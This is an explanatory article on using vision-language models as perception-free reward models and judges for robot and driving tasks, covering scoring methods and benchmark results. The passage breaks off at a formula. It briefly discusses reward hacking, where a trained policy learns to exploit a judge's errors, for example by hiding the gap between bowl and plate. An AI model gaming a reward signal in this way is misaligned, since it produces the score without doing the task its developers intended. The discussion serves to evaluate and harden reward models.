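# Vision-language models as perception-free reward models: what they can and cannot judge

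## What a perception-free reward model is and what it replaces

A vision-language model (VLM) is a machine-learning model that takes images or video together with text and returns text, probabilities or an embedding (a list of numbers that encodes the input). A reward model scores a behaviour or an output, and developers use the score to train a system, select among its attempts or filter its data. A VLM can serve as a reward model. For example, a developer can show it a video of a robot arm with the instruction "put the bowl on the plate", ask how well the robot did, and use the answer as the score. The VLM is a perception-free reward model if no separate stage detects the bowl, measures its position or looks it up in a simulator. If the score is used only for evaluation, the VLM is usually called a judge.

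The established alternative is perception-based scoring, which applies fixed rules to an explicit description of the scene, such as object boxes, maps, joint positions or simulator records. The rules are exact when that description is available, but producing one takes a lot of work. A VLM needs little more than a new sentence to score a new task. Whether its score is as trustworthy depends a good deal on what the score is used for.

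### Reward, policy and rollout

Reward is a term from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes a loop in which an agent (a robot, a car, a program that clicks through websites) receives an observation from its environment, its policy chooses an action, and the environment returns the next observation. One recorded attempt at a task is called a rollout.

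Each step also earns a reward, a number R(s, a) for taking action a in state s. Training looks for the policy π with the highest expected return:

J(π) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + … ]

Here E is the average over rollouts from the policy, and the discount γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of later rewards. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 at step 100 adds about 0.37 to the return.

The environment fixes the states, the actions and how one state leads to the next, but somebody has to write the reward. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) treats a reward model as a proxy for what the task designer wants, and the designer often starts with only a loose description. Its example is a simulated walking figure whose reward combines survival, forward movement and a penalty for effort. None of those terms specifies walking properly. If the terms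 don't capture the designer's intention, the policy can collect reward without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking.

The simplest reward for a goal is 1 when the current state accomplishes it and 0 otherwise. This reward is hard to learn from because a policy that never succeeds by luck receives only zeros. The usual fix is to reward closeness, for instance with the negative distance from the current state to the goal. If the goal is to put a bowl on a plate, the reward then rises as the bowl gets closer to the plate. A dense reward scores every moment of a rollout, while an endpoint judgment gives the whole rollout a single score, and a model can be good at one and poor at the other.

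### From image patches to an answer

Many current VLMs have three parts, which *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes for a widely used family of open models. A vision encoder turns the image into a grid of feature vectors. A small network, the merger, compresses neighbouring vectors and converts them into visual tokens, which have the same format as the tokens for pieces of words. A large language model then processes the visual tokens and the words of the question together and produces the answer one token at a time, choosing each from a probability distribution over possible next tokens.

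The amount of compression matters for judging fine detail. In Gemma 3, another open model, the encoder cuts an image of 896 × 896 pixels into a 64 × 64 grid of 4,096 patches, each 14 pixels wide, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). Averaging then shrinks the grid to 16 × 16, so the language model receives 256 visual tokens, each covering a block 56 pixels wide. The model can detect a gap of three or four pixels between the bowl and the plate only if evidence of the gap survives the averaging. Other designs compress less. *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes patches with a stride of 14 pixels and a merger that groups them in fours, which gives one token per block 28 pixels wide. Qwen3-VL also feeds features from three depths of the encoder into the first three layers of the language model to preserve more visual detail.

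For video, Qwen3-VL puts a text timestamp, such as "3.0 seconds", before each group of frames.

To connect the parts, the Qwen team first trained only the merger, on about 67 billion tokens of captioned images, general visual knowledge and text in pictures, and then trained the whole model on roughly two trillion more. Some of that data taught the model to locate and count objects, so a user can ask it for a bounding box. A perception-free reward model maps the pixels and instruction directly to a score without requiring a bounding box, and any information it computes about the bowl's position stays inside the network.

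### Scoring from a description of the scene

Take the bowl again, and suppose a simulator records the position of every object. A designer might write:

success = 1 if the distance between bowl and plate is at most 3 cm and the gripper is open; otherwise 0

The gripper condition excludes cases where the robot is still holding the bowl over the plate. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses the same task to illustrate conventional reward design. The dense part of its reward is the distance to the target, and success requires a resting bowl and an open gripper.

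A rule like this gives the same answer every time and takes almost no compute, and anyone can read it to find out why an attempt failed. It also never mixes up two bowls, because the simulator attaches a name to each set of coordinates. But it checks only the conditions its designer included, so a bowl lying upside down on the plate would pass.

Rules can also return graded scores rather than just pass or fail. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 ways to check robot behaviour, gives the example of a requirement that the gripper close within 0.25 m of the table. The score is the margin to the limit, so closing at 0.2 m gives a positive score, closing at 0.05 m a higher one, and closing at 0.3 m a negative one.

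All of this requires knowing the object's coordinates. A physics engine reports an object's pose exactly, but a camera system only estimates it, so Wan and colleagues find simple true-or-false tests on the final state only in simulation. LIBERO, a common benchmark for robot policies, runs such a test on the simulator's state for every task. On a real table, someone must first build a way to measure the coordinates.

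Roboticists have complained about this for years. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019) called the extra instrumentation a significant bottleneck, because each new task needs its own. *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) listed the available workarounds: building a complete computer-vision system to detect objects, devising a task-specific way to compute the reward from pixels, or fitting sensors to every environment. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning; Lessons We've Learned* (2021) gives the example of a motion-capture device that measured how fast a four-legged robot walked. The device supplied only that measurement, so it would not help with a task such as folding a towel.

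The effort of conventional reward design was tolerable while each robot learned one skill. Robot policies now attempt many tasks in many places, and as Liang and colleagues point out, that effort grows with every task a general policy adds. The strongest practical argument for a VLM is that the same model can score the bowl, the towel and a drawer nobody had planned for, although each query takes more compute than a distance check.

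### What "perception-free" means

Driving researchers first used "perception-free" to describe planners. A planner outputs the path a car should follow, and an end-to-end planner does so directly from raw sensor data. *Enhancing End-to-End Autonomous Driving with Latent World Model* (Li, Fan et al., 2024) divides end-to-end planners into two kinds. Perception-based planners also learn to detect objects, track them and segment the map, tasks that require labeled data. Perception-free planners skip these tasks and learn only from recorded trajectories. *GGDriver* (2026) still uses the term this way, describing its planner's training as perception-free.

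The full phrase seems to date from June 2026, when *DriveReward* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposed "adapting VLMs as unified, perception-free reward models" for scoring planned driving paths. The paper argues that rule-based scores inherit every error of the detector they rely on, and that they require dense annotation, which limits how much data can be used. Its model takes one front-camera image, the car's speed and acceleration, a navigation command and a candidate path, then writes out its reasoning and a set of scores.

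"Perception-free" means something slightly different for reward models than it did for planners, where it described training without perception labels. DriveReward's model doesn't meet that standard. A simulator computed many of its training labels by rule, including those for collisions and leaving the road. A larger VLM wrote the accompanying explanations from images on which the researchers had marked the collision points and boxed the vehicles involved. Only the finished model works from images without these markings. For a reward model, then, the term describes what the model needs when scoring, not whether its training data was annotated.

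Using a large model does not make a score perception-free either. Wan and colleagues describe Eureka, in which a language model writes reward functions as Python code. That code computes the reward from the simulator's variables, so the scoring is as perception-based as the bowl rule.

Despite its name, a perception-free reward model still has to find the bowl, tell it from the other bowl and see whether it touches the plate. Perception remains a weak point even in the strongest general models. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting objects, naming colours and saying what is in front of what. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, although only 58% of the questions came with an image, and extra reasoning time helped far less with perception than with text. The best five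 models still answered 96% to 98% of all the questions correctly on a single try. The test did not involve reward models, and it deliberately used questions that some model had already failed, so the figures are a poor guide to how often a VLM misjudges a robot video, but they do show that perception is where to expect errors. If a VLM returns only a score, an engineer has nothing to inspect that is comparable to the detected box used by a rule, which can be seen to sit on the wrong object.

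### Four uses, and how much each demands

How good a score has to be depends on the decision that follows from it. Liang and colleagues argue that the required fidelity grows with optimisation pressure, meaning how hard the system pushes to make the score go up. Four uses, from the least demanding to the most:

- Selecting among attempts. A policy proposes several rollouts or actions and the system keeps the one with the highest score. Only the order counts: scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 lead to the same choice as 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. If the order is wrong, a worse attempt wins, or a developer who is comparing versions of a policy ships the wrong one.
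- Filtering data. Developers discard the low-scoring attempts and train on the rest. Keeping the best fifth of the attempts at one task again requires only an order, but a fixed cut-off across many tasks requires 0.7 to mean roughly the same thing in each. The two kinds of error also differ in price, since a false positive puts a failure into the training data and a false negative merely wastes a good example.
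- Monitoring a run. The score has to arrive while the robot is still moving, from incomplete evidence. Sentinel, a monitoring system that both surveys discuss, asks a VLM during the run whether the robot is still making progress. A correct verdict that comes after the glass has hit the floor is of no use to a monitor.
- Supplying dense reward for training. The score must be right at every moment, including moments when the robot undoes its own work. The policy also changes in response to it, and training steers towards whatever scores well. In a fixed set of videos a rare error stays rare. Under training, the policy may learn to produce it on purpose.

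The strongest current evaluators rank whole attempts well enough for the first two uses, according to Liang and colleagues' tests, but none is yet good enough for the last two.

Wan and colleagues instead rank runtime gating, in which the score decides whether an action may go ahead, above training reward. They argue that both need a score without exploitable regions, but a gate must also respond within milliseconds, and its mistakes can break hardware. The two rankings differ mostly in what they measure. A monitor that alerts a human operator puts little optimisation pressure on the score, even if a single missed alarm can do serious harm, and a gate that alone controls a moving arm may well belong at the top. For the narrower question of how faithfully a score must follow the task, optimisation pressure seems the better guide, because it predicts whether the system will search for the score's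 mistakes.

### Availability and credibility

The same survey offers two useful criteria for comparing a VLM with the alternatives, availability and credibility. Availability covers the resources a verdict requires, how early in a rollout it arrives and how often one can ask for it. Credibility is how much one can learn about the task from a high score. Wan and colleagues sort their verifiers by the source of the judgment and find that credibility falls as availability rises.

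People are the most credible source of reward because a person who watches the video can apply the intended meaning of almost any instruction, but they are slow and expensive, and they sometimes disagree. Rules are inexpensive and repeatable once the state information is available, and they are trustworthy to the extent that the rule and the measurements represent the task. Learned models, including VLMs, can score any frame of any rollout at low cost, but their credibility depends on how well they generalise. Signals that the policy already computes, such as its own uncertainty, rank last. They need almost no extra computation, but they describe the policy's state more than the task's.

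The trade-off is a qualitative reading of the literature, and simulation is an exception. In simulation, a rule on exact state is highly credible and takes almost no effort to apply, and researchers have trained robot policies to near-perfect performance using only a simulator's success check. But someone first had to build the simulator and write the check. The survey's claim is about the physical world, where state information is hard to obtain, and it holds up well there.

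VLMs fall at more than one point on this scale. Developers who train a VLM on robot data can compare its scores with real outcomes on the robot it will be used with. A zero-shot VLM, used with only a prompt, has to transfer to a new robot and a new task before anyone has made that comparison. It is the most readily available version and has the least evidence behind it. Wan and colleagues cite a case in which frontier models, used as rewards, scored a failed attempt to open a drawer as a success.

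Most of the evidence on these questions comes from robotics, because cameras can record robot failures that are hard to describe with rules. Driving offers the cleanest comparison, since public driving datasets include the boxes and maps needed to compute a rule-based score alongside the VLM's. Rules are harder to apply to generated images and video. A generated picture of three red cups has no simulator behind it, so a rule would first have to run a detector on the picture. For tasks on a computer screen, files and database entries show exactly whether a program booked the right flight, but each application stores them differently, and an outside evaluator may have only the screenshot.

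## How a score is obtained from a vision-language model

A VLM can return an embedding, a written answer or the probabilities of possible answers, and developers have built rewards from all three. They have also varied the question, the number of images and the model's training. These choices largely determine what kinds of errors the score contains.

### Similarity between an image and a sentence

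Early rewards of this kind used CLIP, a 2021 model with one encoder for images and another for text. Both encoders output vectors in the same space. During training on captioned images, the vector of an image moves towards the vector of its own caption and away from those of other captions, so the angle between two vectors comes to measure how well a sentence fits a picture. To get a reward, a developer encodes the task description once, encodes each new camera frame, and computes the cosine of the angle between them:

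R = (g · v) / (‖g‖ ‖v‖)

Here g is the vector of the goal sentence and v the vector of the frame. A closer match gives a higher reward.

In 2022, researchers used CLIP to reward a robot arm, but only after fine-tuning CLIP's image encoder on a dataset built for the purpose. *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rocamonde, Montesinos et al., 2023) showed that a large enough CLIP model can provide rewards zero-shot, without fine-tuning, and called the method VLM-RM. In a simple pole-balancing task, the reward was highest when the pole stood upright, and the policy learned to keep it upright. In a task that involved driving a car up a hill, training failed with the simulator's plain graphics but succeeded after the researchers added realistic textures.

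The main experiment used a simulated humanoid robot and eight poses, each specified by a sentence such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". One researcher watched 100 attempts at each pose and counted an attempt as a success if the robot held the pose for at least half of the time. The robot succeeded in every attempt at kneeling, sitting in the lotus position, standing up, raising its arms and doing the splits. It put its hands on its hips in 64% of attempts, and never stood on one leg or crossed its arms. Standing on one leg may be physically impossible for this robot, which has round feet. Standing with hands on hips or arms crossed looks much like ordinary standing, and the researchers suspect that CLIP could not distinguish these poses from it.

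Even the successes depended heavily on the image and the model. With the simulator's original colours and camera, the robot knelt in 36% of attempts. More realistic textures raised this to 91%, and a better camera position raised it to 100%. With three smaller CLIP models, the success rate on the same task was 0%. Yet the agreement between CLIP's rewards and human labels improved smoothly with model size, so it did not show the model size at which a policy would start to learn.

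VLM-RM also has an optional correction, goal-baseline regularization, for the parts of an image vector that have nothing to do with the goal. The developer writes a second sentence that describes the neutral scene, in this case "a humanoid robot". The line through the vectors of the two sentences represents the change from neutral to goal. The correction moves the frame's vector part of the way onto that line before measuring its distance to the goal:

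R = 1 − ½ ‖α · proj(v) + (1 − α) · v − g‖²

In this formula g and v are unit vectors, proj(v) is the point on the line nearest to v, and α sets the strength of the correction. With α = 0 the result is the plain cosine, because ‖v − g‖² = 2 − 2 g · v for unit vectors. With α = 1 the correction removes everything off the line, including any relevant detail missing from the two sentences. Most values in between gave better rewards than either extreme. The humanoid success rates came from the plain cosine. In a separate test on kneeling, the correction brought the rewards closer to human labels, especially for the smaller models.

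Similarity scores typically err by being too coarse. An image of a bowl beside a plate and an image of a bowl on a plate show the same objects and share most of their pixels, so their vectors are likely to be close together. *Preference VLM* (2025) plots the cosine reward over an expert's demonstration of a task. The reward reflects some of the progress but does not track it closely, and the paper describes such rewards as often too coarse for fine manipulation.

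### Preferences between two images

Models such as GPT-4V and Gemini can answer questions about an image, so a developer could simply ask for a score between 0 and 1. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *RL-VLM-F*, considered such scores too noisy and inconsistent, and asked the model to compare two images instead. Their system repeats the following steps as the policy learns:

1. The policy acts, and the system stores the camera images.
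2. The system draws two images at random and asks the VLM to describe each one and compare how well they achieve the goal.
3. A second prompt includes that written comparison and asks for a label: 0 if the first image is better, 1 if the second is, and −1 if there is no discernible difference. The system discards pairs labelled −1.
4. A separate reward network learns to give each image a number that agrees with the labels, and the policy trains on these numbers.

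The VLM therefore labels only a sample of image pairs, and the reward network supplies the score for every step.

The fourth step uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that converts two scores into the probability that one item beats the other:

P(B beats A) = exp(r_B) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

Suppose image A shows the bowl beside the plate, image B shows it on the plate, and the untrained network scores them 0.2 and 1.0. The formula gives B a 69% chance of being preferred. If the VLM chooses B, the loss is −ln 0.69 = 0.37, and training pushes the scores apart in proportion to 0.31, the probability the formula gave A. If each score moved by exactly 0.31, they would become −0.11 and 1.31, and B's probability would rise to 81%. If the VLM wrongly chose A, the loss would be 1.17 and each score would move by 0.69 in the other direction, to 0.89 for A and 0.31 for B. Real training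 takes much smaller steps over many pairs, so one wrong label does little harm.

If the VLM picks B in 70% of comparisons, the loss is lowest when B's score is 0.85 higher than A's, since ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. Random mistakes therefore shrink the difference between the scores without changing their order, but a consistent mistake reverses the order. For example, if the VLM regularly picks images in which the arm hides the gap between bowl and plate, the network learns to reward hiding the gap.

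The scores also have no fixed zero. Adding 10 to both scores leaves the probability unchanged, so a score of 1.31 does not mean that the bowl is on the plate. Liang and colleagues write in their survey of robotic reward models that such values are meaningful only for ranking items like those in the training comparisons.

In tests on seven simulated tasks, including folding a cloth and straightening a rope, Wang and colleagues found that preferences produced better policies than raw VLM scores or CLIP similarity. Progress on all seven tasks can be judged from a single image. Other judgments, such as whether a robot is lifting or lowering a bowl, require more than one. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) therefore compares short segments of behaviour, each represented by its first, middle and last frame.

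In another extension, *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) has the VLM rank several images at once and fits the reward with the Plackett-Luce model, which treats a ranking as repeatedly choosing the best of the remaining images. With two images, this model is identical to Bradley-Terry. Ranking four images gives six pairwise comparisons in one query, but misreading one image can corrupt three of them.

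### A yes/no verdict and the probability behind it

A preference between two attempts can rank one above the other without showing that both failed. To find out whether an attempt succeeded, a developer can show the VLM a video of it and ask.

In *VLAW*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) used a vision-language model to filter training data. Their video model generated 500 imagined robot attempts per task in each round, and they wanted to train the robot's policy only on the successful ones. They gave 16 frames of each attempt to the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL and asked whether the robot had completed the instruction. Qwen3-VL was not accurate enough zero-shot, so they fine-tuned it on real attempts with success labels.

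They found that asking for a direct yes or no tended to give verdicts that were too optimistic. A written answer also discards information, because the model may give "yes" a probability of 0.51 in one case and 0.99 in another and produce the same word. The researchers therefore read the probability itself and accepted an attempt only if "yes" scored above 0.8. To compare the two rules, they labelled 40 attempts by hand, of which 22 were successes and 18 failures. The direct yes/no answers sorted them as follows:

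| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Successes | 15 | 7 |
| Failures | 8 | 10 |

Of the 23 accepted attempts, 8 were failures, or roughly 35% given the small sample. The 0.8 threshold substantially reduced the number of accepted failures. A stricter cut-off also tends to reject more real successes, so it makes sense when a video model can easily generate more attempts, but not when each success takes an hour of robot time.

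A probability of 0.8 also does not necessarily mean an 80% chance of success. A developer has to choose the cut-off by checking it against labelled attempts, and a different model or robot may well need a different cut-off.

### Completion percentages for shuffled frames

A dense reward has to show when the robot made progress, so one verdict per attempt is not enough. In *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*, Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024) showed a VLM every frame of a video in chronological order and asked how complete the task was in each. The answers rose steadily whatever happened in the video. They suspect that the order of the frames offers a shortcut, because VLMs train on videos in chronological order, and a model that assigns higher numbers to later frames is right on most successful recordings without examining the task.

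Their method, Generative Value Learning (GVL), removes the shortcut by shuffling 30 frames from a recording. It then prompts the model for a completion percentage, from 0 to 100, for each frame. The model has to estimate progress from the content of the frames. It generates the percentages one after another, with all the frames and its earlier answers as context, which helps keep the percentages consistent. When the researchers instead asked about each frame separately, the results were close to random.

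GVL keeps only the first frame in its original position and shows it to the model as an anchor, because many robot videos look equally plausible backwards. Without this anchor, the frames of a drawer being opened could also show a drawer being closed.

Ma and colleagues introduced value-order correlation (VOC) to evaluate the predictions. VOC is the rank correlation between the predicted percentages and the true order of the frames, and it ranges from −1 to 1. Suppose the model sees frames 2 to 5 of a recording in the order 4, 2, 5, 3 and answers 70, 20, 100 and 45. In time order, these values are 20, 45, 70 and 100, which gives a VOC of 1. If the robot had dropped the bowl halfway and the values had been 20, 45, 30 and 25, the VOC would be 0.2.

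The researchers also used VOC as a success detector, rejecting attempts that scored below 0.5. They reasoned that failed attempts contain repeated or irregular movements that are hard to put in order. Without shuffling, successes and failures had nearly the same distribution of VOC scores. Even with shuffling, the detector could miss some failures, because a robot that smoothly places the wrong bowl on the plate may produce frames that are just as easy to order as those of a success.

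A developer can also give GVL an example: the shuffled frames of another recording with their correct percentages. This usually improves the estimates, even if the example shows a person doing the task instead of a robot.

The method is weakest when a frame's appearance does not show how far the task has progressed. Ma and colleagues give the examples of wiping and stirring, in which the same view recurs many times. In two of their real-robot tasks, opening a drawer and removing gears, the overhead camera's resolution was too low to show progress, and the percentages became noisy. GVL as described also needs a finished recording, so it is better suited to scoring stored data than to live monitoring.

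### The probability of "True"

GVL worked well with Google's Gemini models and badly with open ones. Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *TOPReward*, thought that the open models might understand the videos well enough but be poor at writing numbers. Their method never asks for a number. The prompt states that the video shows a robot completing the given task, asks whether this statement is true, and breaks off where the answer should come. The score is the logarithm of the probability that the next token is "True":

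r_t = log P("True" | frames 1 to t, instruction)

The researchers chose "True" because its probability differed most between successful and failed attempts. To get a curve over time, they repeat the query on increasingly long opening segments of the video, running the model once for each.

Suppose the probability of "True" is 0.02, 0.10, 0.40 and 0.80 after each quarter of an attempt. The logarithms are −3.91, −2.30, −0.92 and −0.22. To draw a progress curve, TOPReward rescales them so that the lowest value in the attempt becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, which gives 0, 0.44, 0.81 and 1. The rescaled curve no longer shows whether the attempt succeeded, because a failed attempt with probabilities of 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05 would also produce a curve from 0 to 1. Comparisons between attempts therefore have to use the raw score. Live use also requires the raw score, because the highest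 and lowest values are known only at the end of the attempt.

In this method, each query shows the frames in order rather than shuffled, without the rest of the recording or the scores from earlier queries, so the model can't simply write a rising list of numbers. It can still use cues that tend to come with time, such as an arm that has finished moving and withdrawn. The paper cautions that a high VOC does not rule this out, because VOC measures only order.

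The method is sensitive to formatting. Wrapping the question in the markers that chat models use to separate a user's turn from the reply can reduce performance substantially. The researchers omit these markers with open models, but Google's interface requires them, which may explain why TOPReward did much better than GVL on Qwen3-VL but worse on Gemini 2.5 Pro. A developer also needs access to token probabilities, which a text answer does not include.

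### Models fine-tuned on robot data

Developers can teach a VLM the scale they want instead of looking for a better question. For *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two sizes of Qwen3-VL to grade the final state of an attempt from 1 to 5, given video of the whole attempt. A 1 means no change relevant to the goal, a 2 means a small but insufficient change, a 3 means good progress with a major requirement unmet, a 4 means a single minor requirement is unmet, and a 5 means every requirement is met. They chose grades over a success verdict because, in simulation, policies learned faster from a learned progress score, and five grades worked about as well as a continuous scale.

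The main obstacle was a shortage of failures. Most of the videos came from Open X-Embodiment, a collection of about a million robot demonstrations, nearly all of them successful. A model trained only on these could do well by answering 5 every time. The researchers created failures from the successes in two ways:

- Counterfactual instructions keep the video and change the task. A VLM describes the video, a language model proposes other instructions that the same video would satisfy only partly or not at all, and a final VLM check discards unsuitable ones. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot earns partial credit for putting the pepper on a shelf and none for cleaning the pot.
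- Clipping keeps the instruction and cuts the video short, so the robot stops before it has finished.

The training set also included real attempts by robot policies from RoboArena, a project in which people score how well each attempt went. The full set had 45,072 graded videos. Training left the vision encoder frozen and updated only the later parts of the model.

Training on artificial failures made the smaller model much more accurate on a varied test set. Its average error was 0.85 grades with the full training data, 1.08 without the clipped videos and 1.45 without either kind of artificial failure. On RoboArena videos alone, all three versions had an error of about 0.8. Real failures from one type of robot were evidently enough for judging that robot, but not others.

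Liang and colleagues point out that a fine-tuned judge can reject only the kinds of failure that its negative examples cover. A counterfactual instruction teaches the model to notice when the whole task is wrong. Putting the right bowl on the wrong plate is a subtler failure, because the instruction stays the same and one relation in the scene changes. A five-grade scale is also coarse, so a model that grades final results well may miss a small setback along the way.

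Robometer, which Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOMETER*, describe, produces three outputs from one model. It starts from the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL and adds small networks, called heads, that read the model's internal state at extra tokens inserted into the input:

- The progress head gives a value from 0 to 1 after every frame. Each progress token has access only to the current and earlier frames, so the score can be used live. The head spreads its prediction over ten intervals and returns the average.
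- The success head reads the same tokens and estimates whether the task is complete.
- The preference head reads a token at the end of two videos and predicts which one better carries out the instruction.

The three outputs need different labels. In a successful demonstration of T frames, frame t gets a progress label of t/T, so the fourth of eight frames counts as 50% complete. The success label is 1 for the last frame and 0 for every earlier frame. Failed attempts have no obvious progress scale, since a robot may get most of the way and then knock everything over. A preference label only requires knowing which of two attempts was better, so the model can learn from failed attempts that nobody has scored for progress.

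Its training data, RBM-1M, contains more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot, along with videos of people. The researchers built pairs of videos from it in three ways. Some pairs compare a success with a failure, or a more complete attempt with a less complete one, at the same task. Others combine videos of two different tasks with the instruction for only one, and the video that doesn't match the instruction gets a progress label of 0 throughout. The rest use a successful video with part of it played backwards, and the progress labels fall during the reversed part.

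Both kinds of progress label have a flaw. Under the t/T rule, a robot that waits for two seconds before grasping the bowl gets credit for waiting. Rewinding teaches the model that progress can fall, but as Liang and colleagues note in their survey, a real setback runs forwards in time. A dropped bowl falls, bounces and perhaps rolls away, whereas a rewound video shows the bowl travelling neatly back to where it started.

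### Pair and Sequence queries

The same model can judge the same video differently depending on how much of it a query shows. Liang and colleagues queried seven general-purpose VLMs in two styles. A Pair query presents two observations from one video, and a Sequence query presents all the sampled observations in order. In both cases, they checked whether the model correctly identified each one-second step as a rise or a fall in the task state, meaning the task conditions that actually held.

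With Sequence queries instead of Pair queries, all seven models were correct more often when they reported a fall, but they missed more falls. With Pair queries, about 33% of the falls that GPT-6.1 Sol reported were real, and it detected 36% of those that occurred. With Sequence queries, 74% of the falls it reported were real, and it detected 24% of those that occurred.

A likely explanation is that two isolated images make any local change stand out, whether it is a slipping bowl or an arm passing in front of the camera. A full sequence gives the model enough context to dismiss the arm, but it also encourages a smooth score curve that hides a brief loss of progress. The experiment can't confirm this, because the two styles differ in answer format as well as in the amount of context.

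The query method affects scores enough to change which model looks best. On a measure that gives rises and falls equal weight, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 0.53 with GVL's shuffled frames, 0.56 with a Sequence query and 0.62 with Pair queries. Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher than GPT-6.1 Sol on the same measure with Sequence queries, but lower with Pair queries.

Liang and colleagues conclude that the query is part of the evaluator, and that any reported result should specify the prompt, query style, choice of frames and output format along with the model. TOPReward's trouble with chat formatting supports this conclusion. A developer who validates a judge on Pair queries and later switches to Sequence queries to make fewer calls is in effect using a different judge, and needs to test it again.

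## Ranking and filtering whole attempts

Scoring a finished attempt is the easiest task for a VLM judge, and the best current models do it well. Most of the evidence comes from RRM-Bench-1K, a benchmark that Liang and colleagues published in November 2026 as part of their survey of robotic reward models.

### What RRM-Bench-1K contains

The benchmark has 1,117 videos of real robots attempting 52 tasks, such as wiping a table, putting books back on a shelf and arranging flowers in a vase. It covers five types of robot, three single-arm and two dual-arm. The videos come from RoboChallenge, a platform that runs learned policies on standard tasks and films them with up to three cameras. The failures are the policies' own rather than staged. The researchers drew 1,500 attempts with a mix of zero, partial and full scores from more than 44,000 finished attempts on the platform, and annotators chose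 mainly from these 1,500.

The researchers then labelled the task state of each attempt in three steps:

1. They divided each instruction into units, such as each book that has to reach the shelf, and wrote a rule for how a unit keeps its credit. A placement that has to last loses its credit if the robot undoes it, but a required action keeps its credit after the robot moves on.
2. Annotators went through each attempt frame by frame and marked when the robot completed a unit, failed at one or lost one. Models proposed candidate events, and the annotators accepted or rejected them and added any that the models had missed.
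3. A program combined the units and events into a score over time. The last value grades the attempt as a zero, partial or full success.

In one attempt, a robot had earned two units when it swept the shelf off the table, and its score fell to zero. The researchers also kept a running tally of completed actions for comparison. The tally and the task state end at different values in 73 attempts, over a third of the total, so the 1,117 videos come from fewer than 220 separate attempts. Each camera view counts as a video, and some videos show an attempt again under a narrower instruction, for example covering a single object.

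A second label records whether each view shows enough to judge the task. The evidence is sufficient in 715 videos, partial in 374 and insufficient in 28. Annotators judged the task state from whichever cameras showed the decisive conditions, so a wrist-camera video that misses the placement of a book still has the correct task-state label.

Four contrast suites use these labels to separate real success from its usual signs:

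- Action–Effect separates a motion from its result. A robot may wipe the table with an empty gripper, or press a switch that does not flip.
- Semantic/Ordered Constraint separates a successful manipulation from a correct one. The robot grasps, carries and releases something without trouble, but it is the wrong object, the wrong destination or the wrong order.
- Persistence/Reversal separates a condition that the robot achieved from one that still holds.
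- Visibility separates what happened from what the camera shows, usually by presenting one attempt from a good and a poor viewpoint. With the poor view, a judge should abstain or become less certain.

The correct answer in each suite is an ordering or an abstention rather than a particular number, so the same test works for models that score on different scales. No evaluator handles all four suites, and even models that rank whole attempts well have trouble with wrong destinations and hidden views.

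### The models tested

Liang and colleagues tested 27 evaluators. Nineteen are specialised reward models, including Robometer, RoboReward (4 billion parameters), TOPReward (running on Qwen3-VL), and GVL (running on Gemini 3.8 Flash). Seven are general-purpose VLMs: GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The last, Jev 1.14, returns probabilities over a fixed set of answers instead of text.

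In the endpoint tests, each general-purpose model received one frame per second in chronological order, typically about 15 frames, and gave a completion percentage for each frame. The last percentage was the attempt's score. The results probably understate what general-purpose models can do now, because GPT-6.1 Sol ran at low reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra was not tested, and newer models have come out since.

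### Picking the best attempt and keeping the top tenth

In 28 of the tasks, the recorded attempts ended at different levels of completion. For each of these tasks, the researchers checked whether the attempt an evaluator gave the highest final score was the most complete one. It was in 85% of the tasks for GPT-6.1 Sol and 82% for GPT-5.6 Terra. Jev 1.14 and Flora-Rewarder, a fine-tuned model with 27 billion parameters, reached 75%. A random choice would have been right in 44%.

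Each task is worth 3.6 percentage points here, so GPT-6.1 Sol leads Flora-Rewarder by only about three tasks. That is too few to say which is better, but both are far above chance. TOPReward scored 38%, which is less than two tasks below chance and so is effectively the same as guessing.

The researchers also ranked the attempts by final score and kept the top tenth, as a developer might when filtering training data. Full successes made up 47% of attempts chosen at random, compared with 100% of those kept using Robometer's scores, 93% with RoboReward, 90% with either Flora-Rewarder or the larger RynnValue model, and 87% with GPT-6.1 Sol. Some specialised models did no better than random selection, with ProcVLM at 45% and VLAC-8B at 40%.

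A tenth of the attempts is about 20 at most, so the difference between 87% and 100% may come from two or three attempts. The ranking also seems to pool all the tasks. If so, an evaluator can do well partly by ranking attempts higher when they come from tasks at which the robots usually succeed, and a developer who filtered this way could lose most examples of hard tasks.

Across 11 tasks, 33 attempts achieved nothing at all. GPT-6.1 Sol scored five of them (15%) at least as high as the median full success at the same task, compared with 21% for Robometer and 58% for TOPReward.

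Suppose a developer uses that median as the cut-off, so half of the successes pass, along with 15% of the complete failures. If 500 of 1,000 attempts succeed and the rest achieve nothing, the filter keeps 250 successes and 75 failures, so 77% of the kept data is good. If only 50 succeed, it keeps 25 successes and about 143 failures, so 15% is good. Policies that rarely succeed are often the ones that most need better data, and they need a much stricter cut-off with the same judge.

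### Kendall's rank agreement

The tests above look only at the top of the ranking. Kendall's rank agreement, written τ, covers the whole of it by checking every pair of attempts:

τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

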